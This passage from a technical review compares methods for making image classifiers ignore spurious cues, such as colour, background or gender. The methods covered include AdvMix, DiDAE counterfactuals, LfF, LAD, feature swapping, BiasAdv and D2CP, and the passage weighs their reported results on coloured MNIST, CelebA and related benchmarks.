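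The comparison includes worst-case training on pixels, which changes each pixel by up to 4 or 8 steps on a scale of 255, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another.

| Training method | Attribute 1 | Smiling | Attribute 3 | Attribute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96.49% | 90.22% | 83.52% | 78.05% |
| RandMix | 96.70% | 90.36% | 84.49% | 76.41% |
| Pixel changes up to 4/255 | 95.34% | 91.11% | 81.43% | 76.61% |
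| Pixel changes up to 8/255 | 95.22% | 89.29% | 79.46% | 74.39% |
| Mixup | 97.22% | 90.95% | 85.16% | 76.80% |
| CutMix | 97.18% | 90.88% | 85.67% | 78.50% |
| AdvMix | 97.56% | 92.29% | 85.65% | 79.47% |

AdvMix reduced the error rate on smiling from 9.78% to 7.71%, a relative cut of 21%. It cut the error rates on the other attributes by 30%, 13% and 6%. Training on pixel changes usually lowered accuracy, although the smaller changes improved it on smiling. RandMix improved accuracy only slightly on smiling and lowered it on attribute 4, so access to generated faces alone does not explain AdvMix's results.

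AdvMix improves less on ordinary augmentation than on standard training. On smiling, it was 1.2 points ahead of the next best method. On attribute 1 it led mixup by 0.3 points, and on attribute 3 CutMix was slightly better. The results have no error margins, so differences of this size may not be reliable.

Gowal and colleagues also attacked each trained classifier with a longer version of the same search, counting a test face as wrong if the classifier mislabeled any variant. Accuracy on smiling under this attack was 18.6% after standard training, 23.5% after RandMix and 74.6% after AdvMix. AdvMix should do well because it trains against this type of attack, but it still failed on about a quarter of the faces.

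Some of the successful variants suggest what the standard classifier had learned. Brighter skin and rosier cheeks made it more likely to predict "smiling". Gowal and colleagues think these faces look as if they were photographed with a flash, perhaps at an evening event, where people smile more often. If so, the classifier was using signs of the occasion as a shortcut, but this interpretation rests on a few generated faces.

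### When the split is wrong

Gowal and colleagues concede that finding a representation with the required split is rarely possible, since it is not always clear which variations should affect the label. AdvMix neither learns nor tests the split. As with the unsupervised methods, one cannot tell from the images alone whether a group of latents is irrelevant, so someone has to decide this for each task.

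Fine styles can affect the attribute being labelled. If the task were to recognise blond hair, changing the colour scheme could turn the hair brown while the training label stayed "blond". The search for worst-case edits would favour such changes, because an accurate classifier has a high loss on mislabelled images. The assumption that fine styles leave the label unchanged is plausible for smiling, which depends mostly on the shape of the mouth. Readers cannot judge whether it holds for the three unnamed attributes.

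The coarse styles can also encode the bias. A sofa and a field differ in layout as well as colour, so changing only the fine styles would leave much of the background in place. It would also leave the position of the shoulders unchanged, a coarse feature that the COVID-19 classifiers of DeGrave and colleagues partly relied on. A classifier trained this way could keep using such shortcuts even if it became insensitive to every colour change.

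The search is also limited to what the generator can produce. AdvMix still worked when green and blue digits made up 0.1% of the generator's training data, but a generator trained only on red digits probably couldn't produce other colors. Collecting the generator's training images therefore takes some of the care that the method is supposed to make unnecessary, although they need no labels.

The two experiments also support different conclusions. Coloured MNIST tests a known correlation shift on digits from the same source. CelebA's training and test photographs come from the same collection, and the accuracy figures average over all faces, so they cannot show whether the classifier relied less on any particular bias attribute. None of the experiments used faces from a new source. Gowal and colleagues infer from AdvMix's gains that the fine styles of the training and test sets differ slightly,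 but they did not measure this difference. The gains could also come from ordinary regularisation, as those of mixup and CutMix presumably do.

### Editing the embeddings of foundation models

*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, January 2026) introduced DiDAE, which replaces StyleGAN and its fixed division into coarse and fine styles. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, October 2026) presented an extended version. DiDAE's encoder is a frozen *foundation model*, a large pretrained network for general use, such as CLIP. It turns each image into a vector z, called the image's *embedding*. A *dictionary* lists directions in the space of embeddings, each of which should correspond to one concept, such as hair colour.

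The decoder is a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise. It receives the embedding together with a second code computed from the original image, which preserves details that the embedding leaves open, such as pose and texture. To edit concept k, DiDAE changes the embedding to

z′ = z + (c′ₖ − cₖ)vₖ,

where vₖ is the direction for the concept, cₖ its current amount and c′ₖ the new amount. In the October version, c′ₖ is the highest or lowest amount found in a set of validation images. If the amounts for "male" ran from −3 to 4, for example, a woman's photograph at −2 would move to 4, and everything else in the dictionary would ideally stay the same.

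The directions can come from labels, or from methods that find patterns in the embeddings without labels. On a synthetic dataset called Square, a method that used no labels recovered the brightness of a small square and of its background, but mixed up the square's horizontal and vertical positions. According to both versions of the paper, this happened because the data allow more than one set of axes, the same difficulty as with rotated factors in a VAE.

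DiDAE does not run a gradient search for each image, so it is not strictly worst-case training. To target a particular classifier, it approximates the classifier by a linear rule on the embedding and moves the concept towards the rule's decision boundary. This makes it fast on Square, where Bender and colleagues measured about 48 edited images per second, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for three methods that repeatedly send gradients through a diffusion model. On tissue images, it was only about 17 times as fast as the slowest of these methods.

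### Repairing a classifier with counterfactuals

A *counterfactual* is an image edited to change the classifier's answer. Bender and colleagues use counterfactuals to show people what a classifier relies on and to retrain it, in a procedure called counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). In one test, the target label is blond hair and the bias attribute is being male, with a bias ratio of 98%. Most blond people in the training photographs are women, so the classifier learns to use signs of gender.

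Suppose DiDAE edits a blond woman's photograph to show a blond man, and the classifier's prediction changes to "not blond". A *teacher* then checks whether the hair colour has changed. If it hasn't, the edited photograph is added to the training set with its original label, "blond"; otherwise it is discarded. The classifier is retrained after at most about 800 such additions.

In AdvMix, the irrelevant factors are chosen before training, while in CFKD the teacher identifies them after the edits are made. The teacher could be a person, but in the main experiments it was another classifier trained without the spurious correlation. That classifier contains information the biased training data may lack, and in practice someone who already had such a classifier would not need to repair the biased one.

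Bender and colleagues report results as *Gain*, the share of the remaining error that the repair removes. They measure error using accuracy averaged over all combinations of label and bias attribute. For example, raising this accuracy from 60% to 80% is a Gain of 50%. The main competing method, SCE, creates counterfactuals by gradient search.

| Dataset | Target label and bias attribute | Bias ratio | Gain with DiDAE | Gain with SCE |
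|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Brightness of square; brightness of background | 98% | 77.0% | 90.6% |
| CelebA | Blond hair; male | 98% | 35.5% | 23.4% |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour in tissue image; hospital | 100% | 35.0% | 22.2% |

SCE works best on Square, where the two factors occupy separate regions of the image. On faces, it often changed the prediction through masks and textures that don't look like real photographs, which are less useful for training the classifier. The DiDAE figures are averages over four runs. On Camelyon17, those runs varied by about 10 points and SCE was run only once, so the lead there is uncertain.

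The classifier can improve on Camelyon17 despite the bias ratio of 100% because the teacher supplies the missing information. All three test sets are balanced selections from the same sources as the training data. The Camelyon17 test set therefore has a new balance of hospital and tumour, but the result does not show how the classifier would perform at a hospital outside the collection.

Using a person who judged each direction once as the teacher, instead of a classifier that judged each image, made little difference on Square in a single run (80.1% against 79.2%). On CelebA, the Gain fell from 32.7% to 20.9%, because the directions separated hair colour and gender less cleanly and each judgement accepted or rejected a whole group of images.

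Bender and colleagues also compare CFKD with methods that use labels for the bias attribute. On Square, CFKD achieved a Gain of 80.1%, compared with 56.2% for the best of these methods and 20.8% for Group DRO. Bender and Morik's January results on faces are much closer. Average accuracy over the groups was 74.3% for the biased classifier, 77.5% after retraining only its last layer with a method called DFR, and 78.3% after CFKD. The CelebA dictionary was fitted to labels for hair colour and gender, so CFKD also depended on those labels there.

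Counterfactuals also did better than deleting the bias attribute's direction from the embedding. With a linear classifier on the embedding, deletion gave a Gain of 53.4% on Square and 22.6% on CelebA, while counterfactuals gave 84.7% and 70.6%. Bender and colleagues explain that a foundation model encodes a concept in several redundant directions, so deleting one leaves others that the classifier can use. Editing the image changes all of them together. The researchers did not test LEACE or SPLICE, which choose the deleted directions more carefully.

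### Searching for shortcuts that nobody has named

DiDAE can also rank the directions of an existing dictionary by how much a classifier relies on them. For each direction, it counts the edited images in which the intended concept changed as requested and the real classifier's prediction changed too. It checks the edited images because a change in the embedding may be lost in decoding. For a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats, one direction appeared to change 309 predictions in the embedding, but only 4 passed the check.

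Bender and colleagues had planted a shortcut in that classifier by selecting training images so that fireboats had water jets and lifeboats did not. The water jet ranked first among 6,144 directions. After the repair, average accuracy over the groups rose from 95.5% to 98.1%. Most of the improvement was on images without a jet, where the shortcut should do the most harm.

They also examined a classifier of freight and passenger cars trained on unmodified photographs, and found that it relied partly on railway tracks, a shortcut nobody had reported before. The repair raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, a Gain of 21.6%, but the test contained only 28 freight cars with tracks. Classifying one more of them correctly would raise the average over the four groups by 0.9 points, more than the whole improvement. The edits were also imprecise, often recomposing the entire scene instead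 of adding rails.

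## Finding and removing the bias without bias labels

Labelling the bias attribute takes work, and people can only label a bias they have noticed. Several methods therefore try to infer the bias from how a network learns. They assume that the bias attribute is easier to learn than the target label, so a network trained on biased data learns it first. A network that has learned only the bias can replace the missing labels, because the training examples it gets wrong are probably the bias-conflicting ones.

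### Learning from the mistakes of a biased network

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, checked this assumption on coloured MNIST and corrupted CIFAR-10. The latter is a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, in which each class usually has its own type of image damage, such as fog or pixelation. During training, the loss on bias-aligned examples quickly fell to almost zero. The loss on bias-conflicting examples rose at first, and began to fall only when the bias-aligned loss was near zero.

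Their method, LfF, trains two networks side by side. The biased network minimises the *generalised cross-entropy*

(1 − p^q) / q,

where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is a number between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.5, an example that the network already gets right with p = 0.9 keeps 95% of its gradient, while one with p = 0.1 keeps only 32%. The network therefore concentrates on the examples that fit the rule it learned first.

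The debiased network trains on the same examples, each with the weight

W = L_B / (L_B + L_D),

where L_B and L_D are the ordinary losses of the biased and the debiased network on that example. Suppose the biased network gives "dog" a probability of 0.99 for a dog outdoors, and the debiased network gives it 0.8. The losses are 0.01 and 0.22, so the photograph has a weight of 0.04. For a dog indoors, with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.6, the weight is 0.85.

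Nam and colleagues tested the networks on balanced sets from the same source. Group DRO, unlike LfF, had labels for the bias attribute.

| Dataset | Bias ratio | Standard training | LfF | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 95% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 84.5% |
| Coloured MNIST | 99% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 71.3% |
| Coloured MNIST | 99.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 59.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 95% | 45.2% | 60.0% | 53.2% |
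| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99% | 22.7% | 41.4% | 32.1% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 17.9% | 31.7% | 29.3% |

These averages don't show that LfF did worse than standard training on bias-aligned images. With ten classes and ten colours, a tenth of the balanced test images are bias-aligned. At a bias ratio of 99.5%, LfF scored 63.5% on the bias-conflicting digits and 63.4% overall, so it got only about 62% of the bias-aligned digits right, while standard training got practically all of them right. LfF stopped relying on colour, but it learned the shapes imperfectly because it had few examples to learn them from.

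The method also depends on how biased the biased network is. When Nam and colleagues trained it with ordinary cross-entropy, accuracy on coloured MNIST at a bias ratio of 99% fell from 74.0% to 49.9%, no better than standard training. A network trained this way learns part of the digit as well as the colour, so its mistakes don't reliably show which examples conflict with the bias.

The LfF paper introduces BAR (biased action recognition), a more realistic benchmark of photographs showing six actions. The training images show each action in its typical place, such as climbing on a rock wall, and the test images show the actions elsewhere. LfF raised average accuracy from 51.9% to 63.0%. On CelebA, with hair colour as the target label and gender as the bias attribute, LfF raised accuracy on a balanced set from 70.3% to 84.2%, close to Group DRO's 85.4%.

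### Moving images until a weak classifier is unsure

LfF needs some bias-conflicting examples to emphasise. Darlow and colleagues, who ran the one-pixel experiment, designed latent adversarial debiasing (LAD) for training sets that have none. LAD alters every training image to remove the easy cue:

1. Train a *VQ-VAE* on the images. This is an autoencoder that replaces each vector in the latent representation with the nearest entry in a learned list of codes. The list had 20 codes for the digits and 2,056 for corrupted CIFAR-10.
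2. Train a weak classifier, with a single hidden layer of 100 units, to predict the target label from the codes. It should learn the easy cue.
3. For each image, change the latent representation in the direction that makes the weak classifier less certain, then replace the result with the nearest codes. Repeat this a fixed number of times.
4. Decode the result into a new image and keep the original label.
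5. Train a stronger classifier on the new images.

In the third step, uncertainty means the entropy H of the weak classifier's predicted probabilities, which is highest when all ten classes get 10%. If g is the gradient of H with respect to the latent representation, each step adds

α × (g − mean of g) / (standard deviation of g),

so α fixes the step length for every image. An attack that aimed for a wrong answer could simply paint a 3 in the usual colour of the 7s. Aiming for uncertainty should instead produce a colour that points to no class. Returning to the nearest codes keeps the decoder from drawing implausible images, and Darlow and colleagues found in early trials with ordinary autoencoders that a strong constraint of this kind was essential.

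In AdvMix, a person decides which styles the search may change. In LAD, the search may change any part of the latent representation, and the weak classifier determines which parts change. This works only if the representation separates the two cues well enough to change one without the other, and training a VQ-VAE on the images does not guarantee that.

Darlow and colleagues tested their method on two versions of coloured MNIST, one with coloured backgrounds and one with coloured digits. In the "random" test, the colour or corruption was drawn independently of the class. In the "constant" test, it was the same for every image, as in the original black and white MNIST. They took the LfF results from Nam and colleagues and the ReBias results from the ReBias paper. ReBias trains a network to be independent of another network that can only use colour and texture.

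| Dataset | Method | Bias ratio | Random | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background-coloured MNIST | LAD | 100% | 98.82% | 95.35% |
| Background-coloured MNIST | Standard training | 100% | 0.00% | 10.64% |
| Background-coloured MNIST | ReBias | 99% | 88.1% | – |
| Background-coloured MNIST | ReBias | 99.9% | 22.7% | – |
| Foreground-coloured MNIST | LAD | 100% | 98.86% | 98.34% |
| Foreground-coloured MNIST | Standard training | 100% | 0.01% | 9.90% |
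| Foreground-coloured MNIST | LfF | 99.5% | 63.39% | – |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | LAD | 100% | 39.93% | 51.89% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Standard training | 100% | 12.16% | 21.49% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | LfF | 99.5% | 31.66% | – |

On the digits, LAD came close to the accuracy that networks reach on ordinary MNIST, although its training data were more biased than those used for the other methods. But part of its lead over LfF may come from the network. LAD's final classifier was a ResNet-20, a convolutional network, trained with random crops, rotations and changes of scale, whereas Nam and colleagues used a small fully connected network for coloured MNIST. On corrupted CIFAR-10, where both used a ResNet-20, LAD led by 8 points, but its accuracy was still about half of the 80% that Nam and colleagues obtained by training on unbiased data.

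The score of 0.00% for standard training does not fit the description of the test. A classifier that uses only colour should be right whenever a test digit has the usual colour of its class. With ten colours drawn at random, that would be about 1,000 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits, or 10%. The classifier would score zero if the test set contained no bias-aligned images. Nam and colleagues use such a set alongside their balanced one, so Darlow and colleagues' "random" digits most likely left out the usual colour too. This would change the comparison very little, because LfF's scores on the two kinds of set are almost equal (63.4% and 63.5%).

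Darlow and colleagues used 20 steps for coloured backgrounds, 7 for coloured digits and 4 for corrupted CIFAR-10. The number matters because too few steps leave the easy cue in the image and too many damage the object. Even at 7 steps, some of the 9s had begun to lose their shape. The researchers chose these numbers with "a brief hyper-parameter search and cross validation", but did not state whether the validation images had the same bias as the training images.

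If colour perfectly predicted the label in the validation images, the search would have favoured too few steps, since a classifier that still uses colour makes no mistakes on such images. If the validation images had random colours, the search used the kind of example that LAD is supposed to do without. The results would then show that a good number of steps exists, but someone with only biased data would have no obvious way to find it.

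### Swapping bias features between images

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, address LfF's weakness with rare examples. They first asked whether it helps more to use bias-conflicting examples often or to have many different ones. They trained networks on coloured MNIST containing either 491 or 2,449 bias-conflicting digits, and filled 1% or 50% of each training batch with them. The table gives accuracy on a balanced test set.

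| Share of each batch | 491 different digits | 2,449 different digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.9% | 78.0% |
| 50% | 67.2% | 83.8% |

Using five times as many different digits helped more than using the same ones fifty times as often. A network trained repeatedly on a few hundred digits memorises them, and may never learn, for example, what a slanted 4 looks like. The bias-aligned images contain plenty of slanted 4s, but all in the usual colour.

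Lee and colleagues therefore recombine features from different images. A target encoder produces a vector z_t and a bias encoder a vector z_b, and two linear classifiers, C_t and C_b, each receive both vectors. The training loss is

W × CE(C_t(z_t, z_b), y) + λ₁ × GCE(C_b(z_t, z_b), y).

CE is cross-entropy, GCE is generalised cross-entropy, and W is the weight from LfF. The loss of C_t does not update the bias encoder, and the loss of C_b does not update the target encoder. As in LfF, the bias branch learns the easy cue, while the target branch focuses on the examples that the bias branch classifies poorly.

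After 10,000 training steps, the method also shuffles the bias vectors within each batch. If z̃_b is the bias vector of another image, and ỹ that image's label, it adds the loss

λ₂ × [W × CE(C_t(z_t, z̃_b), y) + λ₃ × GCE(C_b(z_t, z̃_b), ỹ)].

An outdoor dog might receive the bias vector of an indoor cat. C_t must still predict "dog", and C_b must predict "cat". In the pet photographs, combining vectors this way would raise the share of bias-conflicting combinations from 10% to about 50%, and most of the new ones would contain animals from bias-aligned photographs. However, each combination keeps the weight of the image that supplied the animal, so combinations with animals from bias-aligned photographs count for less.

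Delaying the swapping helps because the two vectors are still mixed early in training, so swapping them then produces misleading examples. On coloured MNIST at a bias ratio of 99%, accuracy was 74.0% without swapping, 72.3% with swapping from the start and 81.7% with delayed swapping.

The full comparison includes BFFHQ, a set of face photographs in which the target label is age (young or old) and the bias attribute is gender. Its training set has 19,104 bias-aligned faces (young women and old men) and only 96 bias-conflicting ones. Accuracy on BFFHQ covers only bias-conflicting faces, while the other test sets are balanced.

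| Dataset | Bias ratio | Standard training | LfF | Feature swapping | ReBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 95% | 82.2% | 80.6% | 89.7% | 97.0% |
| Coloured MNIST | 98% | 65.9% | 71.0% | 84.8% | 92.9% |
| Coloured MNIST | 99% | 52.1% | 61.9% | 81.7% | 87.4% |
| Coloured MNIST | 99.5% | 35.2% | 52.5% | 65.2% | 70.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 95% | 39.4% | 50.3% | 51.1% | 43.4% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 98% | 30.1% | 39.9% | 41.8% | 31.7% |
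| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99% | 25.8% | 33.1% | 36.5% | 25.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 23.1% | 28.6% | 30.0% | 22.3% |
| BFFHQ | 99.5% | 56.9% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 59.5% |

Feature swapping beat LfF in every comparison, by up to 20 points on the digits but by only 1 to 3 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 2 points on faces. ReBias assumes that the bias is colour or texture. It did better than feature swapping on coloured MNIST, where that assumption is correct, but much worse on corrupted CIFAR-10. LfF scored 52.5% at a bias ratio of 99.5%, 11 points less than in Nam and colleagues' experiment, so its results seem to depend on details of training.

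(The paper also gives 52.3% for feature swapping on corrupted CIFAR-10 at 99%, in the experiment on the delay. The 36.5% in the table fits the neighbouring results much better.)

Lee and colleagues also tested the separation by measuring how often the output of C_b matched the bias attribute. It matched the colour of 98% of the digits in coloured MNIST, but the gender of only 49% of the faces in BFFHQ, about the same as random guessing. The bias branch had apparently not isolated gender, which may be why swapping added so little on BFFHQ. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that complete separation remains difficult with so few bias-conflicting examples and with attributes as complex as age and gender.

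### Training sets without a counterexample

Lee and colleagues did not test feature swapping at a bias ratio of 100%. Duboudin, Dellandréa and colleagues (2023), in *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation*, tested their own method at that ratio on three datasets. In coloured MNIST, every digit of a class had the same colour. The other two datasets were CIFAR-10 photographs with a small square added to each. The square's colour revealed the class in one, and its position revealed the class in the other. In the test images, the colour or square was the average of all those used in training.

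| Shortcut | Standard training | LfF | Feature swapping | Entropic augmentation | Standard training, no shortcut in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the digit | 18.8% | 9.8% | 14.8% | 97.3% | 99.4% |
| Colour of a square | 10.3% | 10.2% | 10.0% | 78.9% | 77.4% |
| Position of a square | 10.0% | 10.6% | 10.2% | 75.6% | 77.4% |

Without bias-conflicting examples, LfF and feature swapping did no better than standard training. The weights have no such examples to emphasise, and swapping the bias vectors does not remove the shortcut if the target branch has learned it too. All of these methods used a ResNet-18, so none had the advantage of a larger network.

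Duboudin and colleagues' own method, entropic augmentation, resembles LAD. It trains an ordinary classifier, which learns the shortcut, and an encoder that records whatever else a decoder needs to rebuild the image. To separate the encoding from the classifier's features, the decoder also combines the encoding of one image with the features of another to make a hybrid image. The ordinary classifier must assign the hybrid to the class of the image that supplied the features, and the encoder must recover the original encoding from the hybrid. Finally, the decoder generates an "entropic" version of each image, which should make a final classifier's predictions uncertain while keeping the encoded content.

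LAD attacks a weak classifier that no longer changes. Duboudin and colleagues found that attacking their first classifier only replaced one version of the shortcut with another. They instead attack the final classifier, which keeps learning from the altered images and so picks up any new version of the shortcut.

In tests of a smaller version, separating the features helped most where the shortcut covered the object. On coloured digits, the best accuracy without the separation was 67.1%, against 98.4% for the full method. For the coloured square, separating them made almost no difference (69.3% and 69.2%).

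They also chose the settings without using the test data, by checking the final classifier's entropy on the altered images. It should rise slowly throughout training, and a fall means the decoder is destroying information. Someone with only biased data could follow the same rule, a practical advantage over LAD's fixed number of steps.

However, the final classifier trains on both the original and the altered images, so it keeps the shortcut as a second cue. A test with one neutral colour shows that the classifier can recognise shapes when colour is uninformative, but not which cue it follows when a 3 appears in the colour of the 7s. Darlow and colleagues' random colours cover that case. On BAR, which has realistic backgrounds and some bias-conflicting training images, entropic augmentation scored 54.4% and LfF 54.3%, compared with 49.1% for standard training.

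### Attacking the biased network directly

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *BiasAdv*, object that disentangled representations are often hard to learn on real images, and that methods which translate one image into another require complex generators. They use neither. BiasAdv changes the pixels of a training image x by a small amount, choosing the altered image x̃ that maximises

L_B(x̃, y) − λ × L_D(x̃, y).

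L_B is again the loss of a biased network, and L_D is the loss of the network being debiased. The altered image should make the biased network fail but not the debiased one. The debiased network then trains on both the original and the altered image. If the original has weight W, the altered copy has weight β(1 − W), so among the copies, those of bias-aligned images get the most weight.

The changes are almost invisible to a person. In one example, the biased network classified a photograph as "old" with 99% confidence before the changes and as "young" with 99% confidence after them. Lim and colleagues argue that such an image can still act as a bias-conflicting example for a network. In the debiased network's representation, the altered images lay among real bias-conflicting ones.

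In earlier work, training on worst-case changes to pixels did little against shortcuts, and Gowal and colleagues found that it usually lowered accuracy on faces. An experiment on BFFHQ suggests that whether such training helps depends on which network is attacked. Half of the test faces were bias-aligned, so the last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Training | All faces | Bias-conflicting | Bias-aligned |
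|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7% | 54.1% | 99.3% |
| LfF | 75.2% | 63.0% | 87.5% |
| LfF and random noise | 80.4% | 64.3% | 96.5% |
| LfF and attack on the debiased network | 79.4% | 60.8% | 98.0% |
| LfF and attack on the biased network (λ = 0) | 81.1% | 66.1% | 96.0% |
| LfF and BiasAdv | 82.0% | 72.4% | 91.5% |

Attacking the debiased network, as ordinary worst-case training does, lowered accuracy on the bias-conflicting faces. Attacking the biased network instead raised it, and preserving the debiased network's prediction added another 6 points. But random noise alone accounted for 5 of the 7 points gained in overall accuracy, so most of that gain came from training on altered copies of any kind. LfF had overfitted to the 96 bias-conflicting faces, and the noise mainly restored its accuracy on the other faces.

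BiasAdv with LfF also did better than feature swapping, which scored 63.9% on the bias-conflicting faces. On corrupted CIFAR-10, BiasAdv with LfF reached 36.8%, 48.4% and 57.8% at bias ratios of 99.5%, 98% and 95%, about 7 points above feature swapping each time. Lim and colleagues report such gains relative to the earlier score, so their "22.8%" improvement on this dataset is the rise from 30.0% to 36.8%.

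The improvements were smaller on MetaShift, a collection of real photographs in which, much as in the pet photograph example, the cats are mostly indoors and the dogs mostly outdoors. The table shows accuracy on the worst of the four groups. JTT, another method that doesn't use bias labels, trains an ordinary network and then trains again with more weight on the examples that network got wrong.

| Bias ratio | Standard training | LfF | LfF and BiasAdv | JTT | JTT and BiasAdv |
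|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 61.3% | 62.7% | 64.4% | 60.7% | 65.5% |
| 94% | 57.4% | 57.2% | 58.1% | 56.5% | 61.3% |
| 99% | 51.9% | 52.8% | 53.5% | 53.5% | 55.1% |

LfF and JTT on their own made almost no difference in this test. BiasAdv added between 0.7 and 4.9 points, but many of these gains are no larger than the variation between training runs. The networks were pretrained on a large, general photo collection, which might make the animals about as easy to recognise as the backgrounds. If so, the methods' shared assumption would hold less well here than it does for coloured digits.

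### When the true cue is the easier one

Nam and colleagues swapped the target label and the bias attribute to test what happens when the target is easier to learn than the bias. They trained networks to name the colour of a digit, with the digit as the bias attribute, or the type of corruption in a photograph, with the object as the bias attribute. The bias ratio was 99%, and the balanced test sets came from the same source.

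| Target label | Bias attribute | Trained on biased data | Trained on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 50.3% | 96.4% |
| Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100% |
| Object | Corruption | 22.7% | 80.0% |
| Corruption | Object | 98.3% | 99.6% |

Bias did almost no harm when the target label was easier to learn than the bias. Nam and colleagues call such a bias *benign* and the harmful kind *malignant*. A benign bias needs no remedy, and applying one could do damage, but it is hard to tell which kind a dataset has without bias labels.

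If colour were the target label, LAD's weak classifier would learn colour. The search would then remove colour from every image, and the new classifier would have to predict colour from the digit's shape, which is the bias attribute. LfF's biased network would also learn colour, so the examples it got wrong would be unusual ones, such as mislabelled images.

Duboudin and colleagues ran an experiment close to this case. They coloured every MNIST digit by class, gave 1% of the images a random label, and tested on data of the same kind, so colour remained a valid cue. Standard training scored 99.2%, but LfF scored only 63.9% because its training collapsed after a few steps, as the mislabelled images gained weight. JTT and feature swapping also emphasise hard examples but stayed above 99%, so the failure depends on the details of the method. Entropic augmentation retains the easy cue, which helped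 it score 99.0% here but could hurt it if the colours were exchanged.

Nam and colleagues say their method requires a yes-or-no answer to whether the bias in a dataset is the easier cue to learn. Providing that answer takes much less work than labelling every image, but someone must still suspect a particular bias, or at least know that the obvious pattern is the wrong one.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

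Recent methods try to give the inferred bias a recognisable meaning. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces D2CP, which first trains a diffusion model to describe each image by a set of *concept tokens*, each ideally holding one attribute, such as gender or hair colour. A linear classifier then learns to predict the target label from the tokens. D2CP takes the images that this classifier is most confident about and finds the tokens that contribute most to its predictions in both classes. It treats these tokens as the bias and uses them to give every training image an estimated bias label.

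The next stage uses a large pretrained image network that stays frozen, and only a small number of added inputs, called *prompts*, are trained. One set of prompts produces features for the target label and another produces features for the bias. D2CP removes the directions that the bias classifier uses from the target features, and the directions that the target classifier uses from the bias features. The second removal addresses the problem that Kumar and colleagues identified, in which a bias classifier also relies on target features. D2CP then applies Group DRO to groups based on the estimated labels and to further groups from XRM, an earlier method that infers labels differently.

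The table gives worst-group accuracy. In Waterbirds, the target label is whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird, and the bias attribute is the background the bird was pasted onto. In CelebA, the target label is hair colour and the bias attribute is gender. In this version of coloured MNIST, the target label is whether a digit is below 5, and the bias attribute is colour (red or green). CPT also tunes prompts, but it uses the true bias labels.

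| Method | Bias labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training of prompts | No | 75.0% | 67.4% | 71.7% | 9.4% |
| JTT | No | 86.7% | 81.1% | 69.6% | 69.6% |
| XRM | No | 88.1% | 89.1% | 77.5% | 90.5% |
| D2CP | No | 90.8% | 91.8% | 82.2% | 92.0% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.5% | 88.3% | 80.3% | 88.3% |
| CPT | Yes | 93.5% | 92.0% | 83.2% | 91.3% |

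D2CP had the highest worst-group accuracy of the methods without bias labels and came close to CPT. Three other such methods from 2025, SAS, PPA and GERNE, scored between 87.2% and 89.9% on Waterbirds and between 74.2% and 91.1% on CelebA. Most of the other methods' figures come from their original papers, so differences between the underlying networks may explain part of D2CP's lead.

The XRM labels contribute a good deal to D2CP's accuracy, which fell without them to 83.3% on Waterbirds and 71.8% on MetaShift. These figures are lower than the 85.6% and 75.9% that the estimated labels achieved with neither XRM nor the two sets of prompts. On CelebA, the estimated labels were right for 92% to 99% of the training images in two of the four groups, 80% in a third, and only 50% in the last. That last group is probably blond men, the rarest group and the one where accurate labels matter most.

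D2CP needs no bias labels for training, but Zhao and colleagues selected the version of each network with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. Repeating this step requires knowing the groups in that data or finding a substitute for them. Like the older methods, D2CP assumes that the concept a simple classifier relies on most is the bias. If that concept were the target itself, D2CP would remove it instead of the bias.

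BPA, an earlier method that Lim and colleagues describe, clusters examples by their features and uses the clusters to identify the bias-conflicting ones. It does not require a named bias attribute, but it can only help if the clusters correspond to the bias and bias-conflicting examples exist.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, replace the assumption about which cue is easier with a small piece of outside knowledge. In their example, a training set has only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, labelled 0 and 1. These images and labels could train a classifier of either birds or backgrounds. The two tasks differ in their *superclass*, the general category that the labels belong to, which is "bird" in one and "background" in the other.

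The SupER method uses CLIP, a pretrained model that links images and text, to find the regions of each image associated with the name of the superclass, in this case "bird". A β-VAE encodes the image in two blocks of latent numbers, each with its own classifier for the target label. Training pushes one classifier to rely on the bird's regions and the other to rely on the rest of the image. At test time, SupER uses only the bird classifier. Because every training image has the same superclass, the name gives no information about whether a particular bird is a waterbird, which limits the influence of CLIP's own biases.

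Liu and colleagues report clear improvements over earlier methods, especially when some combinations of label and bias attribute are missing from the training data. They also analyse a linear model with two features that are strongly correlated in the training data and uncorrelated in the test data. They prove that the model does best in the worst case if it ignores a feature that the superclass rules out, but uses both features when both belong to the superclass, because there is no way to tell which one determines the label. SupER therefore penalises large weights in the bird classifier so that it relies on several features.

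This approach suits biases that appear in a different part of the image from the object, such as the background behind a bird or a pet. A map of regions is less useful when the bias attribute covers the object itself. A digit's colour lies on the same pixels as its shape, and a person's gender and age both show in their face.

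## Disentangling compared with rebalancing on medical images

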